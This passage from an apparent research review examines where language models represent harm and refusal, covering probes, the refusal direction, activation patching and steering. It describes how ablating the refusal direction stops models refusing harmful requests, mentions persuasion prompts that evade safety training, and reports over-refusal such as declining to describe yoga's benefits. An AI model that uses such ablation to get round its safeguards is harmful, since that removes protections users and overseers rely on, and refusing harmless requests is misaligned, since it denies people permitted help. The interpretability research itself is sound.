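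The Qwen model also often failed to act on the purpose that the probe could read. It offered unwanted feedback on about a third of the messages that called for recognition. Steering at layer 24 (relative depth 0.67), where the probe identified purpose perfectly, hardly changed this, but steering at layer 28 (relative depth 0.78) eliminated the unwanted feedback.

Nobody in these messages wants anything harmful, and a preference for praise over criticism may be much easier to represent than the difference between a curious user and a dangerous one. Kwon's results make the "abstract intent" part of the claim plausible, but they don't show that a harm signal or refusal uses such a representation.

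### Where the harm signal is strongest

Some researchers find that harmful and harmless requests are furthest apart in the middle layers, and others find that they keep moving apart until the end of the network. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the first pattern in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They plotted the last token's vector in Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful requests, ordinary ones, and harmless ones that models are likely to refuse by mistake. At layer 13 of 32, the harmful requests and those likely to be refused by mistake formed visibly different groups, which increasingly overlapped in deeper layers.

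In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at each layer and measured the cosine between it and the last token's vector (0 at right angles, 1 in perfect alignment). In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for harmful requests stayed near zero until about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and finished at roughly 0.4 or higher, while harmless requests showed no steady rise. Models from three other families followed the same pattern. The layer at which the rise began depended on the kind of harm. Requests disguised to get past safety training crossed a set threshold at about layer 7, and those involving social stereotypes at about layer 19.

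Hoffend (2025) found a similar rise across all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, using 300 sets of three prompts written without obvious trigger words. In one set, two prompts ask in different words how to make a loud bang for a theatre production, and the third asks how to make something that would shatter windows in a crowded area. Hoffend measured the distance between the vectors for the harmful prompt and a harmless one, then subtracted the distance between the two harmless versions. For ordinary harmful requests, the difference rose from about 0.002 at the start to about 0.35 near the end, peaking at layers 75 to 77. The subtraction is a sensible control for wording, but the harmful prompts were also often longer and more specific.

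These results conflict less than they seem to, because in the late layers the last token's vector also reflects the coming reply. The vectors for harmful and wrongly refused requests should converge there because both replies begin with "I'm sorry", while those for harmful and ordinary requests should diverge because the replies begin differently. If a model determined at layer 13 whether a request was harmful and used the later layers to prepare its reply, that would produce both Chen and colleagues' overlap and Mohammad and Bayazıt's rise. The late rise may therefore reflect refusal more than harm. Comparing only requests that received the same kind of reply would help separate the two.

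The measures also pick up different things, so the cosine can rise between layers without harmful and harmless requests becoming easier to separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at layer 10 harmful requests average 1 along the harm direction and harmless ones average 0, with a spread of 0.1 in each group and a total vector length of 20. At layer 28, the averages are 10 and 0, the spread is 2 and the length is 25. A probe would be almost perfect at both layers, and the gap is larger relative to the spread at layer 10. But the cosine for a typical harmful request would rise from 1/20 = 0.05 to 10/25 = 0.4, because the harm component makes up more of the vector at layer 28.

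Chen and colleagues' plots have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a real difference between harmful and harmless requests. The plots use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, so a small but reliable difference may not appear. An overlap in the two plotted dimensions therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the distinction in the other 4,094.

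Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each attention and MLP output in 18 pairs of base and chat models. Attention outputs made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate, mainly in the early layers, while MLP outputs made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. The early layers therefore appear most important by this measure, but the probes' AUC cannot go above 1. Once an early layer has brought it close to 1, later layers can raise it only slightly, even if they replace a crude signal based on words with a better one based on meaning.

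The choice of token matters about as much as the choice of measure. Llorente-Saguer calculated the harm direction in four small chat models in two ways, using either the last token of the chat format or the highest value of each coordinate across all the prompt's tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were 73° apart, although both separated harmful from harmless requests well. In Qwen2.5 models, a direction based on average differences had an AUC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, where a method based on angles stayed above 0.95. Someone using only average differences could have concluded that the middle layers barely encoded harm.

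Tests that control for wording deserve more weight because the choice of method can easily shift which layer performs best. Tsatsos's probes, which had to separate prompts with matched vocabulary, usually worked best at relative depths of about 0.55 to 0.85. The layer-16 probe in *SafeDepth* reached an AUC of 0.946. In Frank's tests on unseen political subjects, the best layer was 12 of 40 in GLM-Z1-9B and 30 of 32 in Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's probes averaged 83.3% across layers 40% to 75% of the way through the network, compared with 99.0% at layer 30. The middle layers usually contain a good harm signal, but the signal is sometimes best in other layers.

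### Rules and limits

The other half of the claim is that the middle layers represent what the model is allowed to do. A representation of a rule would have to change when the rule changes and the request stays the same. The probe studies of harmful requests described above varied the requests but not the rules, so they can't provide this evidence.

The clearest set of tests comes from a study of practical reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, worked with questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They set four conditions for saying that a model has such a constraint and uses it:

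- *Knowledge*: a probe can tell whether the constraint applies, with more than 80% accuracy.
- *Symmetry*: the probe is about equally accurate when the constraint applies and when it doesn't.
- *Routing*: a stronger signal along the probe's direction goes with a stronger preference for the correct answer.
- *Repair*: copying in an activation from a prompt that states the constraint outright moves the model towards the correct answer, and has little effect where the constraint doesn't apply.

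Their probes reached 94.5% at layer 27 of Qwen3-14B and 88.0% at layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B, relative depths of about 0.68 and 0.83. Both models therefore passed the first test, but patching gave very different results. In Qwen3-14B, it moved the preference towards the correct answer by 6.4 nats (units of log-probability), which multiplies the odds by about 600. The same patch changed the preference by only −0.84 nats where the constraint didn't apply, whereas a patch that merely copied the answer should have had a large effect in both cases.

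In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch changed the preference by only −0.07 nats. Li and colleagues conclude that this model encodes the constraint but does not use it. Such a small effect is slightly odd, because copying the last token's vector so near the output would normally carry over the donor's answer too. The effect may be small partly because the model's answers to the two prompts differed little. Their conclusion applies to only one of the two models they examined internally.

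The constraint on where a car has to be is a fact about the world, and no developer trained the model to respect it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, studied something more like a prohibition. Agarwal trained Llama-3.1-8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then trained probes to predict which of the five the model would leave out of a given dish. The best probe, at layer 24 of 32, was 83.8% accurate.

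The model left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19% of the time, so a baseline that ignored the activations and always guessed the more common outcome for each ingredient scored 77.4%. The probe beat this baseline by only 6.4 percentage points. It added nothing at layer 8 and 5.2 points at layer 16, the midpoint. Most of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, and the probe may have detected only whether a dish would normally contain them, rather than a ban on using them.

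Among models that do refuse, the closest evidence is again Frank's, which suggests that the harm signal is separate from the rule. One prompt that scored 8.19 at layer 16 received a factual answer, while another with a lower score, 7.76, received a refusal. A single threshold on that score can't produce this pattern. Across 15 sensitive subjects with eight prompts each, Qwen3-8B refused all eight about Tiananmen Square and only one of the other 112. The model has evidently learned different policies for different subjects, but its behaviour doesn't show where the policy is located or whether the model represents it as a rule. The policy could equally be weights that connect certain subjects to a refusal, with nothing that a probe could identify as "not allowed".

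### Separating intent from topic

Each existing prompt set leaves something uncontrolled. XSTest matches the alarming words but often changes the topic, Frank's pairs change the topic and keep the purpose, and Hoffend's harmful prompts add detail along with bad intent. A better experiment would vary purpose and topic independently.

Kwon's method could be adapted for this. Every prompt in one group would end with the same question about opening a lock without a key, after an opening clause that says the user either is locked out of their own home or wants to get into a neighbour's. Prompts in a second group would end with a question about reading the messages on a phone, which belongs either to the user or to the user's partner. Each purpose would need many different wordings, and a word-count classifier would have to fail on the wordings held back for testing.

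The experimenter would then train a probe on the lock prompts and test it on the phone prompts. If the model represents intent abstractly, the probe should separate the two kinds of phone prompt and give similar scores to prompts that express the same purpose in different words. A probe that detected only the topic would score both kinds of lock prompt the same, so it could not separate the phone prompts either. Repeating the test at every layer, at the same token positions, would show where the probe first succeeds.

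Testing for a rule requires a third change, such as placing the same prompts after operator instructions for a locksmiths' training course and after instructions for a children's homework helper. A representation of intent should stay the same in both settings, while a representation of what the model may do should change. The test set would also need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Without them, a probe could appear to detect intent when it is only predicting whether the model will refuse.

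## Separate representations of harm and of refusal

A signal that separates harmful from harmless requests may represent harm, or only that the model is about to refuse. The first large study of refusal measured the two together, and the direction it found became the field's standard tool.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed this direction as a difference of means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and saved the residual stream at every layer, at each template token. For each combination of layer and token, they averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted:

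r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Features that vary from request to request but are equally common in both groups mostly average out. The direction of r shows how the two averages differ, and its length shows by how much.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on new prompts. They considered only directions that caused refusals when added and barely changed the output for harmless prompts when removed, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might do little more than raise the score of a word such as "I", which begins many refusals.

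In all 13 models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, removing the direction mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B would normally list three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The chosen directions came from relative depths of 0.26 (Llama-2 70B) to 0.78 (Qwen 72B), and ten of the 13 came from the middle third. This support for the middle-layer account is weakened by the selection rule, which had already excluded the latest layers. The source layer is just the one that yielded the most useful direction. Because Arditi and colleagues removed that direction from every layer and token position at once, their result doesn't show where the model needs it.

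The model declined the yoga request on the grounds that yoga is harmful, which also raises the question of whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger", and a difference of means can't settle the question. Suppose that harmful requests add a vector h to the residual stream and that requests the model is going to refuse add a vector f. If the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, subtracting the means gives h + f, and the two can't be told apart. Separating them requires harmless requests that the model refuses, which add f without h, or harmful requests that it answers, which add h without f.

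### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mismatched cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, testing Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. They had noticed that refusal depends heavily on the template tokens, even though the model has already processed the whole request when it reaches them. So they compared the residual stream at the last token of the request with that at the last template token.

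At each token position, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* computes the centre of the vectors for refused harmful requests and the centre for accepted harmless ones. It then checks which centre is closer to the mismatched requests, meaning harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the mismatched harmful requests were closer to the harmful centre and the mismatched harmless ones were closer to the harmless centre. The pattern reversed at the last template token, where requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them. Of the tokens tested, including neighbouring ones, only the last token of the request grouped requests by harm in all the models.

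The second grouping may instead reflect the model's mistaken judgments of harm, if it had misjudged the mismatched requests by the time it reached the template tokens. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the two directions apart by counting refusals.

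They therefore changed the question. The new prompt describes what a user wants and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request now calls for the agreeable word and a harmless one for the negative word, which reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request being judged | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
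|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No (direction added) |

The bomb example is more informative than the cake example, which they emphasise. If the refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake at "No", it may have had no effect. It changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely.

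One reader commented on the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal, since a model that was declining would say it couldn't help. The research team conceded much of this. They replied that the refusal direction may produce words associated with refusing, and that it is unclear whether models represent declining to answer as anything beyond those words. If they don't, the refusal direction is closer to the output than its name suggests.

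Later tests of the harmfulness direction have given mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reversed-answer test and changed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first attempt changed 23%, but a second, which used the same steering strength for the harm and random directions, changed none and moved the replies slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore stronger in Qwen models than in recent Llama models.

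The harm and refusal directions are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. On its own, this would be weak evidence that the representations are separate, because the choice of tokens alone can rotate a harm direction by 73°, a cosine of about 0.3.

 

Other results do support the separation. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal barely changed. They also built a classifier from the harm grouping in Qwen2, which identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past safety training. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to identify harmful requests, caught 17.8% of them. The harmfulness direction varied more across kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. Some developers now treat the separation as a weakness to fix. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions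 together, both in the prompt and in the reply.

This separation complicates the middle-layer account because it is between token positions in the prompt, not between layers. The harm signal is at one token and the refusal signal is at a later one, so attention heads have to carry information between them. They could do so at any layer where both signals are present.

### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

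If a model represents harm and refusal separately, some of the information at the request's tokens has to produce the refusal. That information might be a fairly crude harm signal or the broader knowledge that lets a model judge whether an action is right or wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested which it is in September 2026, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released versions from many stages of its training.

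The test used 42 pairs of similar requests. In one illustrative pair, the user wants help embezzling an employer's money without getting caught in one request, and help managing it honestly and keeping clean records in the other. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between the two requests at layer 16 of 32 and measured the effect on two readouts near the start of the reply, the refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction. The moral-judgement direction was computed from the difference between the model's states before it approved of something and before it disapproved.

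The next step was to copy only part of the difference between the two runs. Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's activations on moral and neutral sentences, such as one about returning extra change to a cashier and one about counting it. The directions along which these differed most form a moral subspace, and its rank k is the number of directions included. For each readout, the result is a fraction:

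R(k) = effect of copying only the first k moral directions / effect of copying the whole difference

If refusal used the model's moral knowledge broadly, R(k) would keep rising for refusal as the patch included more of that knowledge.

| Moral directions copied (k) | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

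Adding more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the third. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as much as copying 16 moral directions. Copying random directions had almost no effect. The figure of 0.24 also means that about three quarters of the patch's effect on refusal came from outside the moral subspace. A simple formula, in which refusal follows moral judgement up to a ceiling of 0.25, fits all four rows closely.

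The moral information was available, and the same patches changed the model's moral judgements, but refusal depended little on it. The sample was small, at 42 pairs. The 95% interval for refusal at k = 16 runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes the judgement figure of 0.66. But when Reblitz-Richardson compared the two readouts directly on a related measure, the difference was 0.21 with an interval of −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. It would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the two readouts differ.

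Reblitz-Richardson summarizes the result by saying that refusal "reads the harm percept". This is fair as a comparison with moral content, but the harm direction accounts for only a third (0.33) of the total. Assuming that their effects add up, the harm direction and the moral subspace would together account for 0.57 even if they had no overlap, so at least two fifths of what moved refusal in OLMo-3 is still unidentified. The rest could be the subject of the request, its phrasing, or something about the user's purpose.

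Moral judgement may not be completely separate from refusal either. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral-judgement direction at layer 16, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62, and none changed from a refusal to an answer. Removing random directions changed nothing. It isn't clear whether moral judgement normally prevents some refusals or whether the direction lies close to whatever determines whether the model refuses borderline requests.

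The two representations also seem to form at different stages of training. OLMo-3's moral subspace was essentially complete by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it by about 40° without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. Safety training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal mechanism, building on knowledge the model already had.

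### Four models, three kinds of result

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral subspace at layer 12 (a relative depth of 0.38) accounted for 0.85 of the patch's effect on refusal and 0.79 of its effect on moral judgement. The harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model appears to depend on about as broad a range of moral content as moral judgement does.

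Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 for Llama because removing harmful content at layer 16 no longer changed the model's refusal signal consistently. At layer 12 of OLMo-3, the corresponding figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. The two models therefore differ even at the same depth, but the gap between refusal and judgement in OLMo-3 is much narrower at layer 12 than at layer 16.

A separate test supports the difference between the models. If Llama's refusals and moral judgements share much of the same computation, disrupting one should affect the other. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction did not lower accuracy.

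Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. Moral directions accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal and the harm direction for 0.38, so harm alone was not enough, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal depended less on moral content than judgement did. GPT-OSS-20B was not patched. While this model was reasoning about a request, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content that remained after removing harm. This correlation does not show what the model's refusals depend on.

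These four models differ in developer, size, training and architecture. Any of these could explain Llama's different result, so the comparison doesn't establish that Llama has a deeper kind of refusal.

### Why harm is not the same as intent

According to the middle-layer account, refusal depends on what the user intends. These experiments found mostly a harm signal, and harm is different from intent. Someone who asks which cleaning products to mix for a stronger effect might poison themselves without meaning any harm, while someone who asks for a neighbour's work schedule might be planning a burglary, even though the information itself is innocuous.

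Neither study was designed to separate the user's purpose from the harm a request could cause. Zhao and colleagues asked their models whether a prompt *could cause harm*, which a model can answer from the likely consequences without representing the user's purpose. Reblitz-Richardson's pairs change the purpose and the consequences together. Embezzling is both a bad aim and a harmful act, so a patch between the two requests carries both.

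OLMo-3's behaviour provides some evidence about intent, and it isn't encouraging for the account. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests in five steps of increasingly bad intent, keeping the wording as similar as possible. For example, a series might start with a request for help setting a monthly budget and end with a request for help laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. OLMo-3 refused about 17% of the requests at the worst step, compared with 62% of an ordinary set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten requests with harmful intent.

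So the model with the most detailed causal evidence hardly reacts to this kind of intent. An intent representation that drives refusal is more likely to turn up in Llama, where refusal depends on broader moral content. But moral content isn't the same as intent, since a sentence about returning extra change differs from a neutral one in the action, its outcome and the person's character. These results justify calling the representation a "harm signal" at most, and in OLMo-3 even a harm signal leaves a large part of the mechanism unexplained.

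### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline harmless requests because they lack the information, can't produce images, or don't know the answer. If one direction controls declining in general, it should appear in these cases too.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some directions were very similar, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes, which had a cosine of 0.92. Others had little in common, such as those for one general set of unsafe requests and for incomplete requests, with a cosine of 0.13. The over-refusal direction was much closer to the safety refusal direction, at 0.63, as one would expect if the model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones.

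Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human.

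Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, they found 517 features on all 11 lists. They describe a shared core of refusal features, along with a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects. The lists are long, however, so parts of the core may have little to do with refusal.

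Their conclusion that steering works like a single control knob also rests partly on settings so strong that Gemma refused almost everything. Any two directions will look alike if both push the refusal rate to 100%. But the directions differed when they were removed. Gemma originally refused half of the harmful test prompts. Removing a direction from the safety or over-refusal categories reduced this to between 0% and 15%, while removing one from the other categories reduced it only to between 34% and 45%. Adding almost any of these directions was sufficient for refusal, but only those related to safety were close to necessary for refusing harmful requests. Llama did not show such a clear difference between categories.

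In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison of two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on a shared topic. For instance, all four might ask how to find a phone number. One prompt concerns a person or thing that doesn't exist, so the model should say it doesn't know. Another concerns private information about a real target, so the model should decline for safety reasons. The other two are answerable versions of these, with as few words changed as possible.

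In six models, three of them trained further to give both kinds of refusal, the two refusal directions had a peak cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, far higher than the 0.13 that Joad and colleagues found between unsafe and incomplete requests. The two studies' categories aren't identical, which may explain part of the gap, but the matched prompts probably matter too. Joad and colleagues took their categories from several datasets, so their directions may include differences in topic and phrasing unrelated to refusal.

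The peak came at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.50, early enough to be consistent with the middle layers committing the model to refusing. However, the overlap was uneven. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from lack of knowledge, while a probe trained on refusals from lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The safety direction seems to be more general, or at least less tied to its own subject.

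The differences between kinds of refusal became pronounced only in the final layers. There, the logit lens linked safety refusals to words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and refusals due to lack of knowledge to words such as "presently". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then determines the grounds.

The first half of that description is more convincing than the second. Their measure of the late difference doesn't adjust for vector length, which usually grows with depth, so some of the sharp rise near the end may reflect larger vectors. The probe results were also lopsided from the early layers on, so the two kinds of refusal already differed there. And a model can hardly commit to refusing before it has detected some reason to refuse. It may use that reason in much earlier layers and incorporate it into the wording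 in the final ones.

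## Patching experiments across layers and tokens

If layers partway through a model determine whether it refuses, copying activations from a refused request into a harmless one should cause a refusal at some depths and not at others. Researchers have run this test since 2023, and the results are the main direct evidence that the middle layers matter. The results also show that the depths at which patching causes a refusal depend on which token the experimenter patches.

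### A signal at a bracket

In 2023, *Refusal mechanisms* patched the residual stream of Llama-2-7b-chat at every layer and token, between requests to make a dangerous object and requests to make a harmless one. Besides the two effects that appear in any model, it found a third in layers 5 to 15 (relative depths of 0.16 to 0.47), at the opening bracket token of the template marker that ends the user's turn.

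The bracket is the same in every prompt, so the signal must have reached it through attention. The experimenters traced most of it to attention outputs in layers 5 to 10 (0.16 to 0.31). Patches above layer 15 had little effect, presumably because later tokens had already copied the relevant information from the bracket.

A patch at a single token therefore works only after the relevant information has reached that token and before later tokens have finished copying it. A peak in the middle layers shows when the information was passing through that token.

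With the patch at layer 9, the model refused to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item" and generated a warning that making a pie without proper training can be dangerous. But the evidence comes from one model and mainly one sentence pattern.

### Following the signal through the prompt

Hu and colleagues ran a more detailed version of the test. They began with one pair of prompts, "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers. At each token, they copied the residual stream from the bomb run into the cake run for three consecutive layers, then moved this window up by one layer and repeated the copying.

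The window matters because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier tokens. If an experimenter overwrites the question mark's vector only at layer 12, attention can bring back information about "cake" at layer 13. Overwriting it at layers 12 to 14 keeps the bomb version in place for longer, but makes the location of any effect uncertain by two layers, or about 0.06 in relative depth.

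Hu and colleagues scored each patch by its refusal loss, the cross-entropy of the words "I'm sorry", which is low when the model gives those words a high probability. They also checked whether the model went on to write a full refusal, because the loss can be misleading when helpful replies also begin with "I'm". As an invented example, suppose the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.01 on the cake request, and gives "sorry" a probability of 0.05 after "I'm". The loss, averaged over the two words, is 3.8. A patch that raises "I'm" to 0.9 and leaves "sorry" at 0.05 cuts the loss to 1.55, but the model will probably still write that it is happy to help. This happened at some positions in the experiment.

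The results fell into three phases along the prompt:

- At the word "bomb", patches had a strong effect from the early layers onwards, as they would in any model.
- At the question mark that follows, patches did almost nothing in the shallow layers and then had a sudden, very strong effect in the intermediate ones. Hu and colleagues call this position the refusal onset.
- At the tokens after that, the effect weakened. It partly returned at the last token before the reply, but stayed below the earlier peak.

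They then tested 40 pairs that covered several kinds of harm and several sentence structures, aligning the prompts on the harmful word because their lengths differed. For each layer and each distance from that word, they counted how often the patch caused a refusal. Patching at the harmful word could trigger refusals at any layer, while patching at the next few tokens did so mainly in the intermediate layers. Individual examples in Qwen2.5-7B about hacking a WiFi network, pornography and stealing a car followed the same pattern.

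A further comparison used 160 pairs in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Patching three layers at the token just after the harmful word made Llama refuse more than 60% of the harmless requests at best, while patching the last token reached only about 30%. Wider patches worked better in both places. When the patch covered six tokens, patching the end of the prompt worked slightly better than patching after the harmful word, but the prompts were so short that the last six tokens included that earlier position too.

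So the information that triggers refusal is unusually concentrated just after the harmful word, in the intermediate layers. Hu and colleagues also argue that the model constructs the refusal decision there. But the same pattern would appear if attention merely copied "bomb" to the question mark and later layers made the decision. The copy would be missing in the shallow layers and present in the intermediate ones, and patching it would stop having an effect once attention had carried the information to later tokens.

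The clearest layer numbers come from a detector for harmful requests that they built on these results. They chose its layers to cover the peaks: 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (0.36 to 0.71 of the model's depth), 10 to 20 in Mistral-7B (0.31 to 0.63) and 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.16 to 0.47). They describe the critical region as the middle third of the model. That description fits Qwen and Mistral, but six of the eleven layers in the Llama window come before the middle third. These are also the layers in which the bracket carried its signal in Llama-2-7b-chat.

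The detector can't narrow this down further because it has the same weakness as a probe. In Llama, it recognised 96.3% of plainly harmful requests using layers 3 to 12 and 98.3% using layers 5 to 15.

### Why there is no single layer

The 40 pairs also showed a diagonal pattern. The further a token was from the harmful word, the deeper the layers in which patching it caused refusals. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a series of handovers in which deeper layers maintain the refusal as the prompt continues.

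The diagonal makes the question "at which layer does the model decide?" hard to answer without specifying a token position. The effective layers may be in the middle of the network at the question mark, but they are deeper a few tokens later, and neither depth is the real location. Two studies that each patch a single, different position in the same model can therefore find different depths without contradicting each other.

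It isn't obvious why the delay occurs, since attention can reach any earlier token within a single layer, however distant. Information may move in steps, from the harmful word to the question mark and then to the template tokens. Or the type of token may matter more than the distance. The tokens furthest from the harmful word are usually template tokens, and the model may read from the request in later layers at those positions. Longer prompts, with a hundred harmless words after the harmful one, would help distinguish these explanations.

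How late the effect can come at the end of a prompt is clear from Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*. They studied a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and 64 layers. Their pairs contain the same objectionable claim but present the speaker's stance towards it differently, and the model refused only one version. They copied the last two positions of the refused prompt into the other prompt and measured how much of the difference in first-word scores this closed. In 13 cases, the median results were:

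| Layer | Relative depth | Share of the difference closed | Cases in which the first word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | up to 0.38 | at most 0.03 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 37 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 51 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 12 |

The share then stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 until layer 60. Fourteen other cases gave a similar curve. Anyone looking only at these two positions would conclude that refusal depends on the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues drew that conclusion from late peaks in three smaller models.

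How important the last token appears also depends on how the reply is scored. Xu and colleagues scored only the first word, whereas Hu and colleagues required a full refusal. After patching the last token in a very late layer, every other position in the prompt still holds the cake request when the model writes its second word, so the model can easily turn back towards helping. This probably explains part of why the last token seemed less important in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

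The same consideration weakens some of the evidence against the middle layers. *C-ΔΘ*, which found that the important components were concentrated in the early layers and the final one, also measured importance at the last token of the input. Its paired runs use the same harmful request and differ only in whether a refusing or a complying text accompanies it, so they can miss components that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the concentration in the early layers still needs an explanation.

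### Taking the harm out again

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches test only whether a signal is sufficient for refusal. Such patches don't show how many layers into the network the model still depends on the signal. Testing that requires removing the signal from a harmful request at different layers and finding where removal no longer prevents refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson did this by patching activations from the harmless request in each pair into the harmful one. The outcome was the change in an internal refusal readout near the start of the reply, so negative numbers mean a weaker tendency to refuse:

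| Model | Patched layer | Relative depth | Change in refusal readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 0.44 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.50 | −0.014 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 16 | 0.50 | −0.62 |

In Llama, removing harmful content weakened the readout at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no consistent effect at layer 16. The 95% interval there runs from −0.084 to 0.052, and the readout rose in about half of the pairs and fell in the rest. In OLMo-3, the removal still had an effect at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits to refusing before layer 16 and that OLMo-3 commits at that layer or later.

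Patching at layer 16 had not become useless in Llama. *Adding* harmful content there still raised the readout by 0.142, with an interval of 0.086 to 0.212. These figures come from 36 pairs written around the level of severity at which Llama refuses about half of the requests, so the readout had room to move both ways. Reblitz-Richardson summarizes the imbalance as

A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

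which is positive when adding harm has the larger effect. For Llama at layer 16, A = (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82. At layer 12, it was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo-3, so removing harm had the larger effect in both. Llama's interval at that layer, −0.47 to 0.03, includes zero, and the two models can't be cleanly separated there. The striking difference between them is therefore specific to the midpoint of the network.

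Early commitment is a natural explanation for this imbalance, but redundant information across tokens would also produce it. If several tokens each carried enough information to trigger a refusal by layer 16, one patch could not remove all of it, even though Llama had not yet committed to refusing.

The sizes of the effects deserve less weight than their pattern. A fuller run of the removal test at layer 12 of Llama gave −0.57, five times the −0.11 from the sweep. The readout is also on a different scale in each model, so OLMo-3's −0.62 doesn't mean it responds three times as strongly as Llama does at its best layer. And a change in the readout may not change the reply, especially in OLMo-3, which rarely refuses requests of this kind.

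Still, a different intervention gives a similar depth for Llama-3.1-8B. When *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* replaced the harmful part of the activations with a harmless average, refusals fell most at layer 14 (relative depth 0.44) and much less at layer 17 (0.53). The result is rough because the experiment covered only four layers, with 32 prompts at each, but both studies suggest that harmful content becomes hard to remove from this model around the midpoint. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the replacement also worked best at layer 14, a relative depth of 0.54.

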